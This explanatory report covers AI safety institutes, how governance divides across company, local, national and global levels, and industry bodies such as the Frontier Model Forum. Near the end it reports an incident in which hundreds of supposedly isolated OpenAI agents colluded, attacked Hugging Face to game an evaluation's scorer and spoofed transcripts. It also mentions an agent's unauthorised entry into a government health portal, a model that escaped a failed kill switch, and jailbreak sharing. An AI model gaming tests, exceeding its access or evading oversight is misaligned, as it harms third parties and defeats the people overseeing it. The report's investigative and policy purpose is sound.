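# AI safety institutes, and how local, national and global bodies divide the work

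## What AI safety institutes are and the levels at which they work

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems, does or funds research on their safety, and advises its government about the risks. It usually has no power to regulate. Britain opened the first one in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or something close to it by October 2024. Singapore's is called the Digital Trust Centre and the European Union's the AI Office, but the common term fits them too because they do much of the same work and represent their governments at the same meetings. AI companies also employ safety staff, some cities and states have passed their own rules, and governments have begun to build bodies above the national level.

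The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers promised that the institute would test new models before and after their release, according to that day's government press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. The EU's AI Office opened in early 2024, Singapore redirected an existing centre to the work, and Canada and France announced their own bodies. At a summit in Seoul that May, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, places India, Germany, Brazil and Israel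 in a later wave. By then governments had started to drop the word "safety". Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, and in December the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In autumn 2026 the American body was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The new term covers the same technologies, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*.

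### What an institute does, and what it is not

Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and base their definition of an AI safety institute on what the three share. Each is a government body with a largely technical purpose, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no power to regulate.

A narrow mandate leaves AI in hospitals or banks to the agencies that already oversee those sectors, and lets a small group of specialists focus on the most capable models, which change faster than most things a ministry has to follow. An institute without regulatory powers avoids much of the procedure and political fighting that come with them. State backing brings money, sensitive information from other agencies, and a better bargaining position, since a company that refuses a voluntary test may face a compulsory one later. The institute loses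 much of this bargaining power if companies stop believing that legislation could come.

The work falls under research, standards and cooperation, and all three involve testing. The research is mostly empirical. British staff, for instance, publicly released their testing software, Inspect, and have studied how a developer might write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. For standards, an institute turns test methods into guidelines so that others can repeat the tests. Cooperation means sharing methods and findings between governments, companies and researchers. The largest early example was a scientific report on AI risks that 30 jurisdictions commissioned at Bletchley. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and the British institute ran the work.

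Of the three institutes, only the British one had published substantial work on concrete evaluations by late 2024. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development itself and would adopt tests from its partners. So even the first wave included both institutes that build tests and at least one that planned mainly to apply them.

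The American centre now fits the description of a safety institute somewhat less neatly. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its current page at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, which are typical of first-wave institutes. It also lists comparing American systems with those of adversaries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISSI is still a technical government body without regulatory power, but it is harder to say whether its mandate is mainly about safety.

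A regulator can act on a bad test result in ways that an AI safety institute cannot. A November 2026 Associated Press report, published by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, draws a comparison with the American car-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national safety standards. An AI safety institute can do the equivalent of the crash test. If it finds that a model would help someone build a weapon, it can tell the developer and its own ministers, but it cannot block the release. The EU's AI Office is the exception, because it does the work of an institute and also regulates. Araujo and colleagues see some merit in combining the two roles, since the people who test models may write sounder rules, but they expect most countries to do better by keeping the roles separate.

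Standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), consult widely, which is partly why they are slow. An AI safety institute can have paid experts develop a test method, then give a draft to the standards organisation. Few institutes have planned to set official standards themselves. Britain has left that job to an AI Standards Hub under the Alan Turing Institute, its national institute for data science.

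An institute is hardest to distinguish from a university laboratory, because both do research and hire from the same pool of people. Unlike the laboratory, the institute has access to sensitive government information and often to unreleased models, but it gives up some freedom to publish. Kore and Dhawan note that the British institute keeps some details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, which is sensible. The Associated Press found that the American centre had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August.

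### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a frontier model when the company Anthropic released it in June 2024, but it no longer is. This turnover is a problem for institutes because even a careful finding about last year's model may be of little use in understanding the one people are using today.

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic voluntarily gave the British institute this access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American institute received the results. Such access remains central to the British institute's work. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, from October 2026, describes the institute simply as the body that tests the most powerful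 models before release.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The company Scale AI built a fairly typical one, DualChem, with CAISSI and published it in autumn 2026. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered correctly about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. More worryingly, the models answered in most cases even when they recognised that a question was potentially dual-use. Scale did not distribute the questions widely, because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested.

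A score like this is not yet a measure of danger, because it does not show how much further a novice would get with the model than without it. Measuring that difference, called uplift, means looking at what people manage to do with the model's help. Kore and Dhawan relay a broader complaint from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. The British AI safety institute does not certify any system as safe.

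Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In tests it described in May 2024, the British institute checked whether models were vulnerable to "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards and draw out illegal or toxic output. A red team can change its approach after each refusal, unlike a fixed question set such as DualChem, which is the same for every model. That makes a successful attack strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed attack is weaker evidence of safety because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea.

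A technical standard is a written set of rules or methods that different people can apply repeatedly with comparable results. In China, for example, a national standards committee, TC260, has published guidance on testing the output of generative AI. Araujo and colleagues report that it covers risks ranging from ethnic discrimination and leaked trade secrets to incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Other countries would readily accept the first two but not the last, so a standard for "safe" output is partly a political document. Most of what institutes write is at an earlier stage. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on how to measure uplift. Laboratories do not have to follow it.

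### The levels, from one company to the world

Bodies that work on AI safety exist at six levels. "Local" can mean any of the lowest five, from a single company up to a region such as the EU.

| Level | Who pays | Whom it answers to | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety department | The company, laboratory or university it belongs to | Management, sometimes a board committee | Nothing outside; inside, whatever management allows |
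| Sector-wide body | Member companies or donors | Its members or trustees | Nothing by law; it can set terms for membership |
| City or state body | City or state taxpayers | A mayor or governor, and a council or legislature | Whatever local law provides, such as audits, reports and fines |
| National institute | National taxpayers | A minister or a parent agency | Usually nothing |
| Regional body | Member states, through a common budget | Regional institutions, in the EU the Commission | In the EU, documents, model evaluations and fines |
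| Global body | Governments, in money or staff time | Its member governments | Nothing, unless states agree to it by treaty |

A company's safety department is closest to the model. Its staff can examine a system while it is still in training, months before outsiders hear of it, but they work for the managers whose plans they may need to oppose. In September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies signed a White House accord that bears on this problem. *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that the signatories are to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent outside assessments, and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports. If companies carry this out, a safety department could take its concerns to someone other than the chief executive. But the accord is voluntary, so nobody outside the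 companies can enforce it.

One level up, a sector-wide body covers the whole industry rather than one firm. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and practices, and member companies fund it. Such a body can get rivals to exchange information they would otherwise keep to themselves, but it is poorly placed to discipline the firms that fund it.

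Cities and states have less money and expertise than national governments, but some can impose legal requirements that a national institute cannot. New York City and California have done so without needing a laboratory like Britain's. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit. A 2025 California law requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state office, and it allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties.

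National institutes have the opposite mix of strengths. The British one belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the American one to the Department of Commerce through NIST, and the Japanese one to an agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The Associated Press put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two weeks before that report, in October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had announced a further £120 million for the British institute. This funding does not give either institute a right to inspect anything. If an institute answers to a minister, a new minister can rewrite its mission without a vote in the legislature.

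At the regional level, the EU is so far the only real example. The AI Office is part of the European Commission and began with €46.5 million in setup funding. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation, and those with the most capable models must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer that does not comply. Other regions might pool their efforts without regulating. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists regional institutes among the ideas from an expert workshop. They would appeal to smaller countries, since few of them could staff an institute alone.

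Global bodies can compare findings and try to build agreement about them. Members of the International Network can work together on shared test methods, but the network cannot require them to use any, and its membership is far from global. China was not a founding member and has pushed for cooperation to run mainly through the United Nations, where poorer countries also have a seat. In 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI to assess evidence. The panel has no authority to enter a laboratory or delay a release.

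## The case for many safety bodies, and the case against

The six levels of safety bodies developed largely separately, and the world may not need so many. Supporters give several reasons for having them, but some of these equally support having one large public body. The question for each argument is whether it supports having several testers or only some testing outside the companies.

Much of the debate draws on two works that predate the institutes. The political economist Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, argued that many overlapping decision-making centres can make progress on a global problem without waiting for a global treaty. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared a single global institution for AI with a patchwork of smaller ones and concluded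 that the choice depends heavily on design.

### Paying for safety research

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and its producer cannot easily shut anyone out. A published method for spotting dangerous behaviour in a model fits this definition well. The company that develops the method pays the whole cost, while its rivals get it free. If the company keeps the method secret, fewer developers can use it to test their models. Either way, the company earns back only part of what the research is worth to society, so it has a reason to do too little of it. Governments should therefore pay for some of this research.

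According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), high upfront costs strengthen the argument, as they do for public research grants in general. Harm to outsiders also strengthens it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a vehicle whose failure hurts pedestrians as well as its occupants. Buyers will pay to protect themselves, but perhaps not to protect pedestrians. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions non-consensual intimate imagery, which harms victims who may never have used the product.

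This is mostly theory. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking, and companies might spend more to protect their reputations. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, has since modelled a market in which one company supplies a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. In the model, competition generally led the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier could still invest too little, because it did not receive the full value of its safety work. The model cannot show how large any real shortfall is, but it suggests that the risk lies with the suppliers of the underlying models, the companies that safety institutes deal with.

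All of this supports public funding, but it does not show that there should be many institutes. One agency could spend the money, or a government could give it out in grants. The insurance paper suggests that the law could instead require AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual, which would in effect make them fund safety research together. Governments may also underfund this research, because if Britain publishes its findings, other countries can use them without paying for a laboratory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more generally that free-riding leads to too little spending on safety even when everyone involved recognises the benefits. However, a government that contributes gains staff who can judge the findings, which it would not get by waiting for others to publish.

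However, staff are scarce, which is probably the most practical objection to having many institutes. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how publicly funded institutes compete with rich companies for engineers and scientists. The British institute opened an office in San Francisco partly to be near these workers, but few countries could do the same. Each new institute draws on the same small pool, so if there are many, several may be unable to test a frontier model properly.

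Ostrom's discussion of carbon markets shows how checks can fail when demand for them exceeds the supply of qualified people. She cites a study of 93 randomly chosen projects that claimed credits for cutting emissions. In most cases, the consultants who validated the claims lacked the necessary knowledge, had too much work and spent only a few hours on each project. An AI institute with too few qualified staff could do harm, since a poor test may reassure people more than no test.

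### Testers who do not depend on the company

A tester who relies on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it. Companies pay their own safety departments, and industry bodies usually get their money from their members. Governments that want results they can trust need testers with another source of income.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues make a similar point in *Global AI governance* (2024). In standards and industry-led bodies, they argue, the companies that help write protections often have the least to gain from strict ones. They cite the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded with academics and civil society groups. The digital rights organisation Access Now left in 2020 after concluding that the partnership had failed to change its member companies' attitudes. One resignation is weak evidence, though it fits the argument.

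Public funding makes a tester less dependent on AI companies for income, but the tester still needs them for access to their models. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, notes that institutes need good relations with AI companies to evaluate their models, which is why critics fear that the companies will capture the institutes. Where access is voluntary, a company can respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. The prospect of a job at the same company may also make a tester more lenient.

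Having several institutes helps here, because a company that shuts one out still has to deal with the others. But it also lets the company choose the most lenient one. It could give early access to whichever institute asks the fewest questions and then announce, truthfully, that a government body had tested the model. This is a version of "forum shopping", taking business to whichever institution suits one best. Roberts and colleagues think it could also happen in AI standards, where four international organisations work on the same subject.

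Forum shopping can also do good. Cihon and colleagues describe how campaigners for a landmine ban left a slow forum for a new one and got a treaty. They also describe rich countries moving talks on intellectual property from one international body to another despite poorer countries' protests. The United States led most of the successful cases they found, so the practice seems to favour whoever already has power. In AI testing, that would often be the developer. Institutes could limit the damage by telling one another which tests a company had refused.

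### How many testers it takes to catch a fault

The most intuitive argument for having many safety bodies is that every tester misses something and different testers miss different things, so several testers will catch more problems than one would. The argument depends mostly on testers missing different things, and a simple calculation shows how much.

The following example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Suppose each of *k* institutes misses a given fault with probability *p*. For a share *c* of faults, the institutes all have the same blind spots, so if one misses the fault, they all do. For the remaining faults, their chances of missing are independent. The probability that every institute misses the fault is then

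c·p + (1 − c)·p^k

The first term covers faults in shared blind spots, which extra institutes do not help catch. The second covers the rest, where each extra institute multiplies the chance of a miss by *p*. With *p* = 0.4, the chance that every institute misses a fault is as follows:

| Number of institutes | No shared blind spots (c = 0) | A tenth shared (c = 0.1) | Half shared (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
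| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 18.4% | 28% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 9.8% | 23.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 4.0% | 20.0% |

If one institute has a 40% chance of missing a problem, three fully independent institutes have a 6.4% chance of all missing it. If the three share half their blind spots, that chance is 23.2%, and adding more such institutes can't bring it below 20%. Two institutes that share only a tenth of their blind spots do better than any number that share half, so using different methods matters more than adding institutes.

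Institutes may share blind spots because they use the same software or question sets, or because a company gives all of them the same restricted access. An institute that only reruns a partner's test might catch a mistake in how the partner ran it, but it will miss anything the test wasn't designed to find. It would add more by trying to break the safeguards by hand, or by watching what novices can do with the model. Nobody can work out *c* from the number of institutes. To estimate it, someone would have to plant known faults in a model and compare which testers found them.

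By the same formula, spreading experts thinly can make detection worse. Suppose a government divides its one institute, with *p* = 0.4, into three weaker ones that each miss 60% of faults and share half their blind spots. The chance that all three miss a fault is 40.8%, slightly higher than the original institute's 40%. If the government instead spends the money on improving the original institute and halves its miss rate to 20%, that institute alone matches the lowest rate that any number of institutes like the original could approach with *c* = 0.5. The calculation therefore supports a few competent institutes with different methods more than many small ones.

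It also leaves out false alarms. If each institute wrongly reports a serious fault in 5% of sound models, and their errors are independent, at least one of three institutes will raise a false alarm about 14% of sound models. Each alarm takes up the developer's time, and developers that see many of them may stop taking alarms seriously. Some duplication is still worthwhile, because an independent repeat can confirm or overturn a surprising result, but running the same routine test in ten countries probably isn't.

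### Local knowledge and conflicting demands

Languages, laws and infrastructure differ from place to place, and people who know a place are more likely to notice when a model fails there. A tester who works only in English may miss a safeguard that fails in Swahili, and a tester who does not know how a country's hospitals or power grid work may not see which failures would be dangerous. This is a reason to have more than one body, or at least one body with staff in many places.

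Countries' laws also differ on what counts as a failure, which strengthens the case for many bodies. Roberts and colleagues point out that all G20 members endorse fairness in AI, yet the EU has taken the principle as a reason to ban facial recognition technologies, while China permits, in the name of social stability, systems that recognise ethnicity. A single global tester would have to choose between these interpretations or avoid the subject.

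Developers can face inconsistent demands as a result. Ostrom describes the same problem in climate policy, where a firm's new clean technology may fit the rules in too few regions to repay the investment. The burden would be heavier for small AI companies than for large ones, which can afford a compliance team for each country. It is easier to justify when a test concerns a real local difference, but it is hard to see why the chemistry of a nerve agent should need a separate national test. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly distinguishes catastrophic risks, which call for coordination across borders, from questions on which societies can usefully experiment.

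### Capture, closure and the appearance of action

A single safety body is a single point of failure. A new government can close it or change its mission, and an industry needs to win over only one set of officials. If other bodies do the same work, some of that work will survive. Cihon and colleagues say that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once.

The United States offers some evidence of this risk. A 2023 order by President Biden required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that this oversight disappeared when President Trump rescinded the order. The American centre later lost its director and its publications, which is another reason not to rely on one institute. Other countries' institutes continue to test and publish, though they may lack the classified information and the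 closeness to American companies that made the American centre useful.

Having many bodies is only a partial defence against capture. Cihon and colleagues note that a single institution makes lobbying cheaper, and cite accusations of undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But they also note that a powerful company can afford to send people to every meeting while a small charity cannot, so having many bodies may favour the same companies. Institutes can also fail together. Several governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within a short period, which suggests that political fashions cross borders. And if small institutes rely on tests that one large institute builds, its closure will weaken them all. Because of these shared weaknesses, adding more institutes cannot reduce the chance of losing them all at once below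 a certain level, just as it cannot for the chance of missing a fault.

A more political objection is that institutes let governments appear to act while avoiding regulation. A minister can open a laboratory, join a network and sign a declaration without placing any duty on developers. Something similar has happened with international agreements on AI. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed, and the others faced no consequences.

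It is harder to say whether safety institutes have displaced regulation. The EU built its office as part of a binding law, and California passed a law on frontier models after the American institute was set up. The two can therefore coexist, but these cases do not show what governments elsewhere would have done without an institute to point to. Test results can also help legislators write laws, which is a good reason for institutes to publish as much as they safely can. The objection is strongest against an institute that neither publishes its findings nor passes them to anyone with the power to act on them.

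### One global institution or a patchwork

Cihon and colleagues studied these questions through the history of treaties on trade, the environment and security, and identified six considerations. They defined centralisation as the degree to which one global institution handles the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues.

| Consideration | What it favours | A case from another field |
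|---|---|---|
| Political power | One institution | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
| Efficiency and participation | One institution | Hundreds of environmental agreements multiply meetings, reports and secretariats |
| Slowness and brittleness | A patchwork | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months among 125 from 1986 |
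| Wide membership or strict rules | A patchwork | The Paris climate agreement has few legal obligations, partly so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries used it over intellectual property, and campaigners used it against landmines |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements did come together in the WTO, but only after decades |

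Their worst case is a badly designed central institution that survives, because it could achieve little and still block better efforts for years. If it collapsed, governments could try again, although a public failure would make them less willing. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that fragmentation would probably persist for the time being. They also concluded that someone should monitor whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps. A later article, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), weighs the same trade-offs.

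The paper is about institutions that set policy, so not all of it applies to laboratories. A laboratory can start work without a treaty, so slowness is less of a worry. Efficiency matters more, because equipment and specialists are expensive. The trade-off between wide membership and strict rules applies well to laboratories. A group of countries with capable institutes could agree on demanding tests now, while a group that includes every country would probably have to settle for weaker ones.

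### Ostrom and polycentric governance

Vincent Ostrom and colleagues brought polycentricity into the study of metropolitan government in a 1961 paper. They argued that many formally independent decision-making centres can work as a system to the extent that they take one another into account, through competition, contracts or some way of settling disputes. They were responding to critics who thought that a city region with dozens of overlapping local governments must be chaotic.

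Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the idea on police forces. They compared departments serving similar neighbourhoods and never found a large one that provided direct services to residents better than the smaller ones in the same region. Across 80 city regions, they rarely found two departments providing the same service to the same people. However, regions were more efficient when only a few producers ran indirect services such as radio communication and crime laboratories.

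That difference matters for AI, because testing a frontier model is more like running a crime laboratory than patrolling a street. It needs expensive equipment and rare skills, and much of the result is valid everywhere. Helping a local hospital use a model safely is more like patrolling. People who cite Ostrom in favour of many AI institutes should therefore say which of these jobs they mean.

In her 2010 article Ostrom applied the idea to climate change. She argued that many small and medium-sized groups cooperate, especially when their members can communicate and trust that others are contributing. This contradicts the standard theory that nobody will give something up for a shared benefit unless an outside authority forces them to. Cities and states were already cutting emissions, partly for the local benefits of cheaper energy and cleaner air. She still wanted a global treaty, and warned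 that polycentric systems are "not a panacea". One of the problems she listed was leakage, in which a factory escapes a strict rule by moving to a country with a lax one.

Local cuts in carbon emissions add up even when some countries do nothing, because a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in California helps as much as one avoided in France. Finding faults in AI models can work even better, since one institute can help everyone by sharing what it finds. But local efforts may not add up when the aim is to stop the release of a dangerous model. If one developer in one permissive country publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people anywhere can download it, even if institutes in twenty other countries have been careful.

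Writers on AI have mostly drawn on the hopeful side of Ostrom's work. *The Digital Gorilla* cites her for the claim that overlapping authorities make a system more resilient and adaptable. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists centres that could watch one another and apply pressure in different ways. Laboratories could publish registers of their decisions, buyers could refuse suppliers that do not answer set questions, and large investors could use their holdings. The paper concedes that an agreement among the laboratories would not bind them. Still, a customer's threat to stop buying works differently from a government test, so the two are less likely to fail for the same reason.

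Roberts and colleagues make the more developed case. They would rather strengthen the links between existing institutions than found a central one, and they doubt that the International Atomic Energy Agency is a good model. They argue that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons, and that nuclear materials create a physical bottleneck that AI lacks. The second point is debatable, since Cihon and colleagues had described the supply of computing power as highly concentrated. Roberts and colleagues also doubt that Britain's institute could become the recognised centre of expertise, because Britain set it up alone and other countries responded coolly. Soon after their article appeared, governments agreed in Seoul to form a network, which partly addressed that concern by giving countries other than Britain a share in the work.

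The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year the debate shifted from seeking global coherence to accepting fragmentation. In *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) report that participants in a discussion agreed fragmentation can cause problems unless someone deliberately maps and coordinates the pieces. This is closer to Ostrom's position that independent bodies form a system only if they take account of one another. For AI safety institutes, that means at least seeing each other's methods and results. But *AI Safety Institutes* notes that information about a model's capabilities is often commercially sensitive and can affect national security, so an institute may be unable to share the findings its counterparts most need.

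## Safety departments in AI companies, and bodies that serve the whole industry

A company's safety department can see the commercially sensitive information that government institutes struggle to obtain or share. Its staff can work with the training data, the source code and the checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Outside testers usually see a nearly finished model, although OpenAI has given some of them early checkpoints since GPT-4.

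If a tester finds that a model hides its mistakes, an outsider can report the problem, but the company's safety staff can look for the training task that rewarded the behaviour, change it and train the model again. Meanwhile, they can press for a delay. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The American federal centre could not have ordered that cancellation. The same month, an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, which only people inside a company can do.

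Management decides how much of this power the department has in practice. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Dissolving the team did not necessarily reduce OpenAI's safety work, but the team had no way to make the company keep its promise.

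OpenAI's dismissal of three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information led to a dispute in autumn 2026. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right about that, the dismissals will make outside evaluation harder whatever the reason for them, because evaluators need staff to tell them where to look.

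Large developers now mostly organise safety work around a written framework, which sets out in advance which capabilities, such as help with making a biological weapon, will trigger more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework and supplements its own tests with outside ones. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, points out that OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept full control over safety and security decisions, under commitments to state attorneys general. This is unusual, because at most companies the people who write the thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them all answer to the same management.

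### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. To become a member, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. All six board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work for member companies, most of them in policy or public affairs. The Forum had revenue of $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025, less than a third of the American federal centre's allocation. That pays for a small coordinating office. The Forum mainly produces guidance papers on subjects such as biological risk thresholds and outside assessments.

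The Frontier Model Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million grant programme funded by its founders and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Regulators and academics can use the test as well as the Forum's members. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until it announced its closure in June 2025. The Forum then took over, so an industry body now manages grants meant partly for independent evaluation.

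Members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks

Sharing jailbreaks between companies is useful because someone who gets past one company's safeguards may try the same trick on another's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside it. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much each member contributes. Members also use the Forum to detect companies that copy their models by training on the outputs, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. Copying may create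 security risks, but it also costs the members money, so they would have reason to cooperate against it even without those risks.

Frontier Model Forum staff (2026) argue that information-sharing and incident reporting serve different purposes and need different rules. That seems right, so the members' information-sharing agreement does not replace reporting incidents to a government.

The Forum's latest project is a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from zero to three: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The capability score is zero if the attacker could do the same thing with existing tools, and three if the attacker gets roughly what a model without safeguards would provide. The scale covers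 cyberattacks. It is still a draft, and the Forum advises against relying on it while it takes comments until 21 December 2026.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a stronger body as well, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the plan in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is intended to support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out what companies' voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. The planners had not decided whether it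 should also run tests itself, which could duplicate the federal centre's work.

Accreditation would fill a gap, since anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor. But three companies would then have a large say in who may examine them and their competitors. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will shut out rivals, especially developers who publish their models openly. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, has a similar worry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that laboratories could coordinate on safety. Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that also lobby for new rules.

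### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI investigated and also gave access to two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought AI evaluation needed a neutral outside body.

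Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. In their report, copied in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

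OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed that the agents had acted on their own and were trying to cheat, but they disagreed about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI first reported that the aim was to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. METR concluded that their main aim was to understand how the scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents had found a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. The motive matters for prevention because better protection for the answers would help against agents looking for solutions, but agents trying to fool the scorer would still have a reason to attack.

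The outside team reached a different conclusion from the company's in only six days, which is a good argument for letting outsiders investigate. But the investigation had limits that more cooperation might not have removed. Of the transcripts the investigators examined, 7% were spoofed, so they could not simply trust the agents' records. OpenAI had also defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. That excluded June, when one of its agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. The public learned of this only on 23 September, when Australia's prime minister disclosed it.

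METR has since called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* went further and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes. If companies would not grant this, the commenter wanted the law to require it.

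### Evaluators inside the companies

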